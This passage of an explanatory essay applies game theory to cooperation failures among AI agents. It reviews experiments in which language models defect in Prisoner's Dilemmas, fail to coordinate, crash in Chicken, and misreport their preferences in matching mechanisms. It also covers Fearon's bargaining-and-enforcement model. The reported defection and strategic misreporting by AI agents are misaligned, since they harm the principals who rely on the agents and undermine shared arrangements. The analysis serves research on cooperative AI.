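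A difference between what the agents and the firms care about can also prevent a failure. Suppose both agents in version B care about the firms' total payoff. The total is 4 if both respect the limit, 3 if one does and 2 if neither does, so each agent does best to respect it whatever the other does. The firms still face a Prisoner's Dilemma, and either could gain by replacing its agent with a more selfish one.

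An agent's goals cannot be inferred from its behaviour alone. An agent that always picks the first format may prefer it, may expect its partner to pick it, or may choose whatever is listed first. Shuffling the list tests for the last possibility, and pairing the agent with a scripted partner that always uses the second format helps distinguish the other two.

### When another norm looks like defection

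*Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* contains an example of the harm a wrong diagnosis can cause. In its asymmetric Coin Game, the player that benefits less from the joint coins is sometimes allowed to take a solo coin under a principle that values equality, but not under one that values only the total payoff.

The tit-for-tat agent checked for defection by comparing the rewards from its partner's actual move with those from the move its own cooperative plan called for. Taking a solo coin earned the partner more than the plan allowed, so the agent counted it as defection and switched to a strategy that minimised the partner's reward. This test gives the same result for a selfish move and for one that is fair under a different impartial principle. Out of a best possible score of 1, two agents that both maximised the total reward scored 0.82, and two that were both averse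 to inequality scored 0.95. When the agents followed different principles, one of the two possible pairings scored 0.12.

The agent did not make this mistake in repeated version C, where a mismatch earns the partner nothing. In the Coin Game, the remedy was the norm-adaptive agent described earlier, which checks for a difference in principles before it looks for defection. The score of the pair that had scored 0.12 rose to 0.91 when the agent that maximised the total was made adaptive, and to 0.69 when only its partner was. One likely reason is that the first change corrected the agent that had been punishing.

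Ordinary defection in version B would not pass this check. When one agent exceeds the limit alone, the total payoff falls from 4 to 3 and the worse-off firm's payoff falls from 2 to 0, so neither the utilitarian nor the egalitarian rule could justify it. In a real dispute, though, an agent can exploit a flexible partner by adopting whichever impartial rule favours it. Swapping the agents' positions is one way to test for this, because an agent that sincerely follows the egalitarian rule should keep to it even when the utilitarian rule would earn it more.

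Poor measurement, like a difference in principles, can lead agents to detect defections that have not happened. When the researchers used long simulations of future play to estimate the gain from a suspicious move, the estimates varied so much that agents made this mistake. The researchers compared immediate rewards instead.

### GPT-4 in two repeated games

*Playing repeated games with Large Language Models*, by Elif Akata and colleagues (*Nature Human Behaviour*, 2025), shows how these tests work together. GPT-4, Claude 2, Llama 2 and two older OpenAI models played ten-round games. They scored well in the Prisoner's Dilemma family and poorly in the Battle of the Sexes. Each model's score was its own earnings as a share of the most it could have earned, so a model could score well by defecting.

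In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player scored 8 if both cooperated and 5 if both defected, and a player who defected alone scored 10. After a scripted partner defected in the first round, GPT-4 never cooperated again, even though the partner cooperated in every later round. When the researchers told GPT-4 in advance exactly what this partner would do, it defected in all ten rounds. If mistrust had been the only obstacle, it should have started cooperating. The result is consistent with temptation, because defecting scored more in every round.

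However, GPT-4 started cooperating again when the researchers told it that the other player sometimes made mistakes. This information did not change the payoffs either, so GPT-4's choices also depended on how it interpreted its partner's behaviour.

In the Battle of the Sexes, when both players chose the same option, the player who preferred it got 10 points and the other got 7. GPT-4's scripted partner alternated between the two options, but GPT-4 always chose its own favourite, so they matched in half the rounds. GPT-4 averaged 5 points per round, when it could have averaged 8.5 by following its partner's pattern. Both players scored less because GPT-4 didn't alternate, which rules out a profitable defection.

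The payoffs alone suggest a distributional dispute, since the players rank the two matching outcomes differently. To test whether GPT-4 had missed the pattern, the researchers asked it to predict the partner's next move. It predicted the alternation correctly from round five. When they asked it to predict before choosing, it also began to alternate from round five, and the matching rate rose from 50 to 80 percent, even though the payoffs and the partner stayed the same. The main obstacle was therefore that GPT-4 did not use what it could predict when it chose its own move, which is closer to a coordination failure than to a distributional dispute.

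When two copies of GPT-4 both predicted first, they coordinated in every round, but the division was unfair. They always matched on player 1's favourite, so player 1 got 10 points per round and player 2 got 7.

An experiment with 195 people supports the same reading. When GPT-4 predicted its human partner's move before choosing its own, the two matched more often in the Battle of the Sexes, and the people scored higher. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, joint cooperation rose slightly, but people's scores did not differ significantly. This fits the diagnosis because a better forecast does not change which choice scores higher in that game.

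All these models are old, and the results for newer ones differ. Among Affonso's 25 models, coordination scores ranged only from 0.62 to 0.85, while cooperation rates ranged from 1.5 percent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. This suggests that the models differed much more in whether they resisted the temptation to defect than in how well they coordinated. But the coordination score combines the Battle of the Sexes with other games, including Matching Pennies, in which one player wins only when the other loses. In the Battle of the Sexes scenarios in *GT-HarmBench*, copies of a model matched 47 percent of the time, but each scenario had only one round, so they had no pattern to learn from. Neither result shows whether current models still fail to act on a partner's pattern when they can predict it.

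## Which remedy works on which cause

Anyone who knows a game's payoffs can work out what effect a remedy should have before trying it. This is easy with the three versions of the computing cluster because each isolates one cause.

### Messages and conventions

Having one agent announce its choice first solves version A, because the other agent only has to match it. It fails in version B, where an agent that fully believes its partner will respect the usage limit still gets more by exceeding it (3 instead of 2).

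In version C, an announcement prevents a mismatch but favours the firm that makes it. If Firm 1's agent speaks first, Firm 1 gets 4 and Firm 2 gets 1. If Firm 2's agent speaks first, each firm gets 2. Speaking first therefore raises Firm 1's payoff by 2 and Firm 2's by 1, so the firms may compete to do it. If both announce their own favourites simultaneously, the dispute remains unresolved.

A convention has the same effect as an announcement but doesn't have to be repeated. In version A, a standing rule to use the first format solves the problem without leaving anyone worse off. In version C, the same rule prevents mismatches but always gives Firm 1 the format it prefers, while a rule that alternates between the formats gives the firms average payoffs of 3 and 1.5. In version B, a rule to respect the limit changes nothing unless a firm loses something by breaking it.

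### Fines

Suppose an outside authority fines each agent 1.5 for exceeding the limit in version B.

| Version B with a fine of 1.5 | Firm 2: respect | Firm 2: exceed |
|---|---|---|
| Firm 1: respect | 2, 2 | 0, 1.5 |
| Firm 1: exceed | 1.5, 0 | −0.5, −0.5 |

Respecting the limit is now the dominant strategy. Any fine above 1 has this effect, because an agent gains 1 by exceeding the limit. A smaller fine does harm, because both agents still exceed the limit and their firms also pay the fine. With a fine of 0.5, each firm gets 0.5 instead of 1. If the authority catches only a quarter of violations, the fine has to be above 4 for the expected fine to exceed 1.

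A fine for mismatching does not help in version A, because the agents still do not know which format to use. If they pick at random, they mismatch half the time, and a fine of 1 lowers their average payoff from 0.5 to zero. In version C, when both agents randomise in equilibrium, they match 44 percent of the time without a fine. A larger fine makes them match more often, but never more than half the time.

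The authority could instead fine anyone who uses the second format. In version A, this works as a convention. In version C, a fine above 2 makes the first format dominant for both agents. The firms then get 4 and 1, which settles the dispute in Firm 1's favour even if the authority did not intend that.

### Payments between the firms

In version C, Firm 1 could pay Firm 2 to accept the first format. If it pays t, the firms get 4 − t and 1 + t, compared with 2 each from the second format. Firm 1 gains if t is below 2 and Firm 2 gains if t is above 1, so both prefer the first format when t is between 1 and 2. With a payment of 1.5, each firm gets 2.5.

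Firm 2 can't profitably pay Firm 1 to accept the second format, because Firm 1 would want more than 2 and Firm 2 would gain only 1 from it. Payments therefore lead to the format with the larger total, as the utilitarian rule does, but they also compensate the firm that gives way.

The firms still have to agree on t. Using the first format raises the total from 4 to 5, and the size of the payment determines who gets the extra 1. The payment also creates a temptation that version C did not have. Once both agents use the first format, Firm 1 can save the whole payment by refusing to make it, so the firms may need someone to hold the money.

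In version B, a payment can replace the fine. If an agent that exceeds the limit has to pay the other more than 1, respecting the limit is again dominant, and the money stays between the two firms. If both exceed it, the payments cancel out and each firm still gets 1, so a payment too small to change the agents' behavior leaves neither firm worse off. In version A there is nothing to compensate, because both firms like both formats equally.

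### Lotteries and mediators

A coin flip that both agents can see solves version A. It also solves version C once the firms accept the odds. It can't help in version B, because an agent does better by exceeding the limit however the coin lands.

A mediator that only recommends actions has the same strengths and weaknesses as the coin. A mediator that acts for the agents can do more, because it can base its choice on which agents have delegated to it. In the experiments by Tewolde and colleagues, mediators sustained cooperation in version B this way.

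The same idea works in version C. Suppose the mediator chooses the format by an even lottery if both agents delegate. If only Firm 2's agent delegates, the mediator plays the second format on its behalf, so Firm 1 can get at most 2 by staying out, less than the 3 it expects from the lottery. If only Firm 1's agent delegates, the mediator plays the first format, and Firm 2 can get at most 1 instead of 1.5. But the same threats would support any lottery that gives both formats some chance, so the firms can still argue about which mediator to use. Norm-adaptive agents have a similar limit, since they help only when both accept at least one common rule.

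| Remedy | Version A | Version B | Version C |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent announces its choice first | Solves it | No effect | Prevents a mismatch, but favours the first to speak |
| Convention that names one option | Solves it | No effect without a penalty | Prevents a mismatch, but favours one firm |
| Shared lottery | Solves it | No effect | Solves it if the firms accept the odds |
| Fine above 1 for exceeding the limit or mismatching | Does not show which format to use | Solves it | Does not show which format to use |
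| Payment between the firms | Nothing to compensate | Solves it if the violator pays more than 1 | Solves it if the payment is between 1 and 2, but the amount is open to dispute |
| Mediator that recommends | Solves it | No effect | Prevents a mismatch if both firms accept its choice |
| Mediator that acts for those who delegate | Solves it | Solves it | Solves it if the firms accept its rule |

### From a catalogue of risks to six games

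These predictions apply to agents that maximise their payoffs. Cobben and colleagues tested how language models respond to remedies, using the scenarios in *GT-HarmBench*. To build these, they started with the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of risks from published work. GPT-5.1 identified 604 entries in which several actors' choices affected one another, and judged which of six games could represent each. It then wrote a story for each combination of risk and game, with a version for each player. In one Prisoner's Dilemma, two companies decide whether to delay releasing an AI system to finish safety work or to rush it out. GPT-5.1 also scored the stories for realism and fit with the game, and 1,535 of 1,816 passed.

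GPT-5.1 matched each risk to three games on average, so the name of a risk is not enough to reliably choose a remedy. For example, a race between two AI developers is a Prisoner's Dilemma if each would rather rush even when the other waits, but a Stag Hunt if each would rather wait as long as the other does. In a Stag Hunt, credible reassurance could be enough to end the race. The average of three probably overstates the ambiguity, because the researchers told GPT-5.1 to "be generous about game fit". The number of scenarios for each game also doesn't measure how common each problem is, because about a third of the Stag Hunts failed the final check, compared with about 2 percent of the Prisoner's Dilemmas.

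All six games are symmetric, meaning that both players face the same choices and payoffs. Each of 15 models played against a copy of itself, and the pair succeeded if their choices gave the highest total payoff. Overall, they succeeded in 61 percent of scenarios. The researchers also showed 14 of the models the payoffs alone, with the actions labelled A and B. (Google had withdrawn Gemini 3 Pro by then.)

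| Game | Scenarios | Best joint outcome, with the story | Change with payoffs alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 490 | 47% | −47 points |
| Chicken | 379 | 77% (both swerve) | +2 points |
| Stag Hunt | 317 | 57% | −11 points |
| Pure coordination | 180 | 80% | +18 points |
| Battle of the Sexes | 141 | 47% | −23 points |
| No Conflict, where one outcome is best for both | 28 | 100% | −7 points |

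Removing the story nearly eliminated cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Claude Opus 4.5's cooperation rate fell from 98 percent to zero, and 12 of the 14 models practically never reached mutual cooperation. But the same change raised these models' success in pure coordination from 79 to 97 percent, probably because both copies could simply choose A. Changing how a task is presented can therefore reduce coordination failure while increasing defection.

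Without the story, success in the Battle of the Sexes fell by half, probably because copies of a model more often each chose their own preferred option. Pairing different models raised success by 6 points in the Battle of the Sexes but lowered it by 13 in the Prisoner's Dilemma and 8 in pure coordination, which supports this explanation. Cobben and colleagues attribute the rise to breaking the symmetry between two copies that both choose their own preferred option.

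The effects differed widely between models. In the Stag Hunt, showing only the payoffs raised the success of both Claude models by 20 points but lowered that of Llama 3.3 70B by 62. The whole drop in No Conflict came from Llama 3.2 3B, and some of it may be due to wrongly formatted answers, which counted as failures. Chance explains little of the variation, since when the researchers ran 278 of the scenarios with stories five times on 13 models, 92 percent of the results matched the most common outcome for that model and scenario.

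### Five remedies in a prompt

Cobben and colleagues then tested five interventions on six of the models, each of which added a few sentences to the prompt. They wrote every intervention in a plain style, a formal style, one that emphasised trustworthiness and one that appealed to morality. Each text named an action from the outcome with the highest product of the players' payoffs, usually the cooperative action.

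The next table shows what the added text meant and what a player should do if it believes the text and cares only about its own payoff.

| Intervention | What the researchers told each model | Prisoner's Dilemma | Stag Hunt | Chicken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Message | The other side intends to cooperate | Defect | Hunt stag | Go straight |
| Contract | A binding agreement commits the other side to cooperate | Defect | Hunt stag | Go straight |
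| Penalty | You will pay heavily if you do not cooperate | Cooperate | Hunt stag | Swerve |
| Payment | The other side will pay you enough to make cooperation your best choice | Cooperate | Hunt stag | Swerve |
| Mediator | A respected mediator privately recommends that you cooperate | Defect | Hunt stag, if the other side has the same advice | Go straight, if the other side has the same advice |

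In *GT-HarmBench*, contracts raised the share of best outcomes by only 3 points, while the mediator raised it by 31. Contracts were the most effective mechanism on average in the CoopEval experiments by Tewolde and colleagues, but the two studies use the word for different things. In CoopEval, a contract changed the payoffs of every player who signed it. The contract in *GT-HarmBench* bound only the other side and left the model's own incentives unchanged, so in theory it should not help at all in a Prisoner's Dilemma.

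The mediator's success is harder to explain, because a recommendation doesn't change the payoffs either. The models' average falls 39 points short of a perfect score, with about 17 of those points lost in the Prisoner's Dilemma and 22 in all the other games. If the six models had the same failure rates as the full group, a gain of 31 points would have to include many Prisoner's Dilemmas, where a selfish player should ignore the mediator. The models probably followed the advice because it came from a respected source and named the action to take. Such obedience could be useful, but a mediator might not restrain an agent trained to ignore advice that lowers its payoff.

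The penalty and payment texts have a related weakness because the researchers did not change the payoffs in the scenarios or state exact amounts. They told the models only that the penalty was large or that the payment was large enough. The results therefore can't show how large a fine has to be before models respond to it, which was the decisive question in version B.

The size of the gains also depends on the set-up. An earlier version of the study, with 2,009 scenarios and eight models, found gains of 13 points for contracts and 18 for the mediator. The mediator was the most effective and contracts the least effective in both versions, but the gap between them grew from 5 points in the earlier version to 28 in the later one.

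### Why reassurance caused crashes

Chicken makes up a quarter of the scenarios. In that game, messages raised the rate of mutual crashes from 6 to 26 percent, and contracts raised it to 38 percent. A small average gain from contracts can therefore include larger gains in other games.

The same reassurance can help in one game and hurt in another, as two earlier examples show. In the Stag Hunt, a hunter should go after the stag if it is more than 75 percent sure that its partner will too. In the demand game, a firm should demand 60 if it is more than 80 percent sure that the other will be flexible. Suppose a message raises everyone's confidence from 70 to 90 percent. The hunters switch from hares to the stag, and each gets 4 instead of 3. But both firms stop being flexible and demand 60, so each gets nothing instead of 50.

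This also explains why contracts caused more crashes than messages. A driver has more reason to go straight if the other driver is legally committed to swerving than if the other driver has only said they will swerve.

The experiment probably exaggerates the danger of real contracts. The researchers told each model that the other had committed itself, but then let both choose freely. If a contract had really bound both to swerve, neither could have gone straight, and if it had bound only one, the other could have gone straight without a crash. The messages were more realistic, since two agents can each announce that they will give way and then exploit the other's announcement.

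In Chicken, the crash rate measures harm better than the share of best outcomes does, because a crash is the worst result for both sides in every scenario. The outcome with the highest total payoff varies with the numbers GPT-5.1 chose. Mutual swerving had the highest total in 61 percent of the Chicken scenarios and tied with the outcome where only one side swerves in another 33 percent.

Version C is asymmetric, and Cobben and colleagues left asymmetric games out of the benchmark so that differences in power or information would not obscure how models handle the basic strategic problem. In the Battle of the Sexes, both matches have the same total payoff, so a pair succeeds whichever player gets its favourite. A remedy that always favours the same side would therefore score perfectly. The benchmark can measure whether a remedy prevents a mismatch, but not whether both sides would accept the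 division.

### Formal mechanisms with language models

Another approach builds the remedy into the rules instead of describing it in a prompt. *Mechanism design* is the branch of game theory concerned with designing rules that lead self-interested players to a good outcome. Many of its results depend on *strategy-proofness*, which means no player can gain by misreporting its preferences, whatever the others do. These guarantees assume that players recognise their best strategy, but language models may not.

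Albayaydh and Zhao (2026) tested a sealed-bid auction in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* In their main example, three agents valued an item at 40, 65 and 90. The highest bidder won and paid the second-highest bid, so an agent could not gain by bidding anything other than its true value. In all 30 trials with each of two models, the agent that valued the item most won it. But the winner bid its exact value in every trial with Llama 4 Scout 17B and in only one with Llama 3.1 8B, where winning bids ranged from 75 to 100.

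The inaccurate bids did no harm because the next-highest value was far below them, so checking only who won would not have revealed them. If another agent had valued the item at 85 and bid honestly, a bid of 75 would have given the item to the wrong agent.

The same study suggests that a formal protocol can help agents reach a deal without helping them find a good one. Two agents bargained over two goods, with 100 units of each. One agent valued the first good at 2 per unit and the second at 1, and the other had the opposite values. Giving each agent the good it valued more produces a total value of 400, while splitting both goods equally produces 300, or 75 percent of the maximum.

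| Agreements reached, and share of the best total in those agreements | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 4 Scout 17B |
|---|---|---|
| Free conversation | 90%, 75% | 93%, 76% |
| Required format for offers | 100%, 76% | 100%, 84% |
| Required format, with a program checking each message | 100%, 78% | 100%, 83% |

The required format produced agreement every time. In free conversation, Llama 3.1 8B appeared to fail three times, but two of those were agreements that the scoring program had missed. The checking program made results more consistent, but the smaller model's agreements stayed close to the value of an equal split because the program only checked whether offers followed the rules and didn't search for better trades. Both models are small and old by late 2026 standards.

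Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino (2026), in *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, tested GPT-5.2 without reasoning and Gemini 2.5 Flash on a problem with many possible agreements. Five agents, such as job seekers, had to find partners among five others, such as companies. A set of matches is *stable* if no job seeker and company would both gain by abandoning the agreement to pair with each other.

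The researchers compared free negotiation with several formal procedures. In *deferred acceptance*, job seekers submit ranked lists, and a program applies to each one's first choice. Each company keeps its best applicant for now and rejects the others. The program then sends the rejected applicants' applications to their next choices, and the process repeats until there are no more rejections. With GPT-5.2 and Gemini, this produced stable matches at least 86 percent of the time in every setting. When the agents talked to randomly assigned partners instead, the rate never rose above 60 percent.

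In another procedure, *random serial dictatorship*, a shared lottery sets the order in which agents on one side choose partners. In at least 99 percent of trials in every setting, it produced matches in which no job seeker could have done better without making another worse off. Free negotiation with assigned partners achieved this in at most 46 percent of trials. Agents that could choose whom to talk to did better, and GPT-5.2 reached 88 percent with one set of preferences.

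Both procedures are strategy-proof for the side that submits the rankings, and the models usually reported their preferences honestly. In two of the more difficult sets of preferences, they did so 95 percent of the time under deferred acceptance, compared with about 55 percent for people in an earlier experiment. In some of their reasoning, the models named the procedure or its best strategy, although the prompt mentioned neither. They may have learned the theory from their training data, and if so, they might do less well with an unfamiliar procedure.

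But strategy-proofness did not guarantee honesty. *Top trading cycles*, in which agents in effect exchange their priorities at different companies, is also strategy-proof, but Gemini's rate of honest reporting under it was mostly between 70 and 90 percent. GPT-5.2 was less honest when the story was about jobs than when it was about schools, although the rules were the same. Hoshino and colleagues suggest that models may misunderstand complicated rules or reason too strategically about them.

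A badly designed procedure can also give agents a reason to cheat. In the *Boston mechanism*, companies make final decisions at each step, so a job seeker rejected by its first choice may find its second choice already filled. It can therefore do better by ranking a safer option first. Both models often misreported their preferences under this rule, and the agents that did so frequently got better partners, sometimes leaving others worse off.

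A model that understands the rules perfectly may still cause problems if its preferences depend on the wording of its prompt. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proves that such preferences undermine the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, a general version of the auction described above, in which each participant pays for the loss its presence causes to the others. If wording can reverse an agent's preferences, under some prompt at least one participant does better by misreporting, whatever payments the designer chooses. The result holds even if the designer knows how likely each prompt is, but it does not apply to every mechanism.

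Claude Opus 4.5's behaviour in the Prisoner's Dilemma makes the assumption plausible, since removing the story changed its choices almost completely. This does not prove that its preferences changed, because the model may have interpreted the story as implying goals that the payoffs left out. A principal can reduce the risk by stating its own valuation instead of leaving the agent to infer it from the prompt.

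## Whether the three causes are stages of one problem

Each version of the computing cluster example isolates one cause of failure, but two firms sharing a real cluster would probably face more than one. They would have to agree on how much each may use and then keep to their shares. Fearon argued that almost all international cooperation involves both steps, and that sorting cases by type is therefore a mistake.

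### The argument against sorting

The argument has four steps:

1. There is nearly always more than one way to write an agreement, whether it concerns weapons, trade, currencies or pollution.
2. The parties rank at least some of these versions differently, so they have to bargain before they can cooperate.
3. Most agreements then give somebody a reason to cheat, so the parties also have to monitor and enforce what they agreed. (Fearon allows a few exceptions, such as guidelines for air traffic control.)
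4. Most attempts at cooperation therefore involve a distributional dispute followed by a temptation to defect, and no single two-by-two game describes them.

Fearon suspected that this was why scholars struggled to agree on which game fitted a given case. Cobben and colleagues found that most strategic AI risks fitted several games, as one would expect if he was right.

Fearon's targets included the debate over which type of problem is more common. In *Global Communications and National Power* (1991), Krasner argued that states' conflicts over communications were about which point on the Pareto frontier to choose, not how to reach it. States had little trouble allocating radio frequencies before the 1970s, when they mainly wanted to avoid interference. New technologies then changed the balance of power, and states fought over the allocation. Their bargaining power mostly determined the outcome.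 In radio broadcasting and remote sensing, where power was very unequal and states disagreed on basic principles, the stronger states did as they pleased and no common rules developed. Fearon reads Krasner as claiming that distributional problems are more common than cheating in general, which goes further than Krasner's summary of the communications cases.

Stein had used the same history of radio, but classified the later demands for planned allocation as a collaboration problem, like the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two careful scholars thus classified the same dispute differently, which supports Fearon's complaint.

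Snidal gave distribution less weight. In *Coordination versus Prisoners' Dilemma*, he accepted that repeated dealings could make states care more about the exact division of benefits, but he expected that the stability of a coordination outcome would usually matter more. The two views are compatible because Snidal was concerned with whether an agreement lasts, while Fearon was concerned with how long it takes to reach. States also have more reason to bargain hard over an agreement that will last.

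### Holding out, then keeping the deal

Fearon put the two problems into one model. Two states can adopt one of two deals, x or y, which are numbers between 0 and 1, with x larger than y. State 1's payoff per period is the number they agree on, and State 2's is 1 minus that number, so State 1 prefers x and State 2 prefers y. Until they agree, State 1 loses c1 per period and State 2 loses c2.

In the first phase, each state waits for the other to give in, which game theorists call a *war of attrition*. In the second, the states play a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma under the deal they chose. A state that breaks the deal gets a payoff of *a* per period until the other notices, which takes time Δ, and then both defect forever. Both states discount the future at a rate *r*, so a payoff *t* periods away is worth e^(−*rt*) of its face value. A low *r* means the states are patient, and it has the same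 role as the high chance of another round had earlier.

Keeping deal z forever is worth z/r to State 1. Breaking it is worth

[a(1 − e^(−rΔ)) − c1·e^(−rΔ)] / r

because State 1 gets a until the other state notices and loses c1 per period from then on. State 1 keeps the deal if the first amount is at least as large as the second, which simplifies to:

rΔ ≤ ln[(a + c1)/(a − z)]

The condition for State 2 has c2 in place of c1 and 1 − z in place of z. A deal is enforceable only if both conditions hold.

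Suppose x is 0.7, y is 0.3, both costs are 0.2, and a is 1.5. Either deal leaves one state with 0.3, and that state is more tempted to cheat. It keeps the deal only if rΔ is at most about 0.35, whereas an even split would hold for rΔ up to about 0.53. At a discount rate of 0.1, the uneven deals hold if cheating is detected within about 3.5 periods, and the even split holds if it is detected within about 5.3.

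If both deals are enforceable, the states have something to fight over. By waiting a little longer, State 1 pays y + c1 per period, since it could have conceded and received y instead of losing c1. What it may gain is the better deal for good, worth (x − y)/r more than the worse one. State 1 is willing either to wait or to concede only if State 2 gives in at a rate of r(y + c1)/(x − y) per period. The same reasoning gives a rate of r(1 − x + c2)/(x − y) for State 1. Adding the two rates and taking the inverse gives the expected delay:

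(x − y) / (r[1 + c1 + c2 − (x − y)])

With the numbers above, the states take 0.4/r periods on average to agree, which is 4 periods when r is 0.1 and 40 when r is 0.01.

Earlier theorists had treated patience as good for cooperation, because a patient state fears retaliation more. In Fearon's model, patience also makes holding out for a better deal more attractive, since the deal would bring benefits for longer and each period of waiting matters less. He concluded that a long future can make agreements easier to enforce but harder to reach.

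### What the longer wait costs

Forty periods sounds ten times as bad as four, but the states in the second case also care much more about what happens after period 40. In the example, the two states together concede at a rate of 2.5r. When an event arrives at a constant rate, the average discount on what follows it is that rate divided by the rate plus r:

2.5r / (2.5r + r) = 5/7

The states lose 2/7, or about 29 percent, of the discounted gains from cooperation whether r is 0.1 or 0.01, because the discount rate cancels out. For other deals and costs, the share lost is (x − y)/(1 + c1 + c2), the size of the disputed prize divided by the states' total gain from agreeing.

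In absolute terms, when r is 0.1, immediate agreement is worth 14 to the two states together, and they lose 4 of that. When r is 0.01, it is worth 140 and they lose 40.

This weakens the claim that patience works against cooperation. Patience lengthens the standoff, but by the states' own valuation they lose no larger a share of the possible gains. If patience also makes the two deals enforceable, it raises the share they obtain from zero to 71 percent. The longer delay still matters to anyone less patient than the states, such as a firm's customers who cannot use a service until two suppliers agree.

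Fearon also analysed a version in which each state knows only its own cost of delay, drawn from between 1 and 2, and the winner takes the whole benefit. Time again appears in the solution only multiplied by the discount rate, r, so the share lost is the same at every discount rate. He gives the expected delay as (ln 8 − 1)/r, or about 1.08/r, but that is the average time at which the more stubborn state would have given in. The contest ends when the first state gives in, after (1 − ln 2)/r on average, or about 0.31/r. The corrected delay is still inversely proportional to r.

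The model also allows quick agreement. In other equilibria, one state may concede at once, and the formula for delay applies only if neither does. In one of Fearon's examples, two states that discount the future by 10 percent a year agree within a year 63 percent of the time, even in the least efficient equilibrium.

### Failures that nobody sees

States that expect any deal to collapse have no reason to bargain seriously over terms. They may instead discuss how to make monitoring possible, sign something vague or not talk at all. Serious negotiations therefore happen mostly where enforcement looks manageable, so when they fail, the cause is probably something other than enforcement.

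Suppose 60 of 100 possible agreements would be unenforceable, so the parties never try to negotiate them. They negotiate the other 40, and 10 of these talks break down over terms. Someone who studies only the negotiations would find that every failure was a distributional dispute, and would miss the 60 agreements that the temptation to defect had prevented.

Fearon found the pattern he expected in case studies. Accounts of the 1978 Bonn economic summit contain little sign that governments feared cheating. World trade talks have repeatedly stalled over who would make the next concession. In the Kennedy Round of the 1960s, the decisive concessions came just before the American negotiators' authority ran out. But Fearon acknowledged that such cases cannot show which obstacle is more important overall, because they include only negotiations that took place. The agreements that states sign may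 also be a biased sample. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued that states commit themselves only as far as they expect to be able to enforce.

To reduce the bias, Fearon looked at a whole area of policy over time. The history of arms talks between the United States and the Soviet Union fits the selection effect. In the 1950s the Soviet Union refused inspections on its territory, and the talks were not serious. In 1963 the two sides agreed to ban nuclear tests in the atmosphere, which each could easily detect. Satellites then made it possible to count some weapons from space, and later talks were mostly about which missiles to include and how many each side could have.

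However, it does not show that monitoring was the only obstacle in the 1950s. In a 1955 memo, US Secretary of State John Foster Dulles argued that the Soviet economy could not keep up the arms race indefinitely and that the United States should not give up its bargaining power for little in return. Dulles was holding out for better terms, and better monitoring alone would not have changed that.

Enforcement can also fail visibly. Drezner (2000) studied economic sanctions imposed jointly by several countries and concluded that enforcement difficulties, not bargaining problems, undermined them. Private traders evaded the sanctions, or participating governments backed out. The selection effect therefore makes visible defection less common but does not eliminate it.

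### Cures that expose another cause

In a single round of version B, the firms have no stable agreement to argue about. Repeating the round makes a stable agreement possible, and many are possible if the firms are patient enough.

Suppose both firms can see a random signal. In a share q of rounds, it allows Firm 1 to exceed the limit while Firm 2 respects it, and in all other rounds both respect it. Firm 1 then averages 2 + q per round and Firm 2 averages 2 − 2q. If either firm exceeds the limit when the signal doesn't allow it to, both exceed it in every later round. Firm 2 can gain 1 by cheating in any round, but it then loses an average of 1 − 2q in each later round. It keeps to the arrangement if (1 − 2q)δ/(1 − δ) is at least 1, where δ is the chance of another round.

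When δ is 1/2, this holds only if q is zero, which means equal restraint. When δ is 0.8, it holds for any q up to 0.375. Firm 1 could then demand to exceed the limit alone in more than a third of rounds, and Firm 2 would still do better by accepting than if both firms exceeded the limit again. Firm 2 could demand the same for itself. Repetition therefore makes cooperation possible but also creates a distributional dispute. Fearon notes that this happens in practically every endlessly repeated game with mixed motives, if the players are patient enough.

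Better monitoring can have the same effect. In Fearon's model, with the numbers used earlier and a discount rate of 0.1, a detection lag of 4 periods makes both uneven deals unenforceable but not an even split. If the states could adopt the even split, they would have no reason to hold out for 0.7, because neither could trust the other to honour such a deal. Cutting the lag to 3 periods makes the uneven deals enforceable, which gives each state a reason to hold out for 0.7.

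Contracts raise the question of terms even more directly, as their unequal results in CoopEval showed. Settling a distributional dispute can also create a temptation to defect, as the payment between the firms did in version C.

The sequence does not always end with enforcement, either. Fearon points out that when circumstances change, a party may threaten to stop cooperating to renegotiate a deal. An agent that exceeds its limit might be cheating for a quick gain or demanding a larger allowance. Granting a larger allowance would satisfy the demand but could encourage cheating.

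### Turning defection into coordination

Some remedies do the opposite and replace a temptation to defect with a coordination problem. Barrett (2013), in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, showed that a known danger point can do this without any outside authority.

In the cluster, suppose that the machines crash if either agent exceeds the limit, and that a crash costs each firm 2.

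| Version B with a certain crash | Firm 2: respect | Firm 2: exceed |
|---|---|---|
| Firm 1: respect | 2, 2 | −2, 1 |
| Firm 1: exceed | 1, −2 | −1, −1 |

An agent no longer gains by exceeding the limit if the other agent respects it. But if the other agent is going to cause a crash anyway, an agent loses less by exceeding the limit than by respecting it. The game has become a Stag Hunt, in which each agent should respect the limit if it thinks the other is at least 50 percent likely to do so.

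Barrett applies this reasoning to the game that Huynh and colleagues later gave to language models, in which six players with 40 units each must contribute 120 between them or probably lose everything. With a 90 percent risk of loss, a player does best to contribute the fair share of 20 if the others do the same, but a player who expects nobody else to contribute does best to give nothing, and keeps 4 on average. In the original experiment, only half of ten groups of students reached the target. Barrett blames the rule against communicating and shows that a treaty would solve the problem. If one player left the treaty, the other five would do best to contribute 84 in total, leaving that player to contribute the remaining 36. No player has a reason to leave, because it would keep only 4 instead of 20.

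This depends on knowing how much excess use the cluster can bear. Suppose nobody knows, and each agent that exceeds the limit adds 30 percentage points to the chance of a crash.

| Version B with an uncertain crash | Firm 2: respect | Firm 2: exceed |
|---|---|---|
| Firm 1: respect | 2, 2 | −0.6, 2.4 |
| Firm 1: exceed | 2.4, −0.6 | −0.2, −0.2 |

The game is a Prisoner's Dilemma again, and mutual excess is now worse than it was before there was any danger. Barrett reaches the same conclusion about climate treaties, where fear of an uncertain threshold increases the need to cooperate without making it easier. Uncertainty about how bad the catastrophe would be makes little difference. Experiments with groups of people in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* suggest that uncertainty about the threshold may have to fall to between 30 and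 10 percent of its value before fear of crossing it leads to collective action. Even then, an early warning did not guarantee that groups would avoid crossing it.

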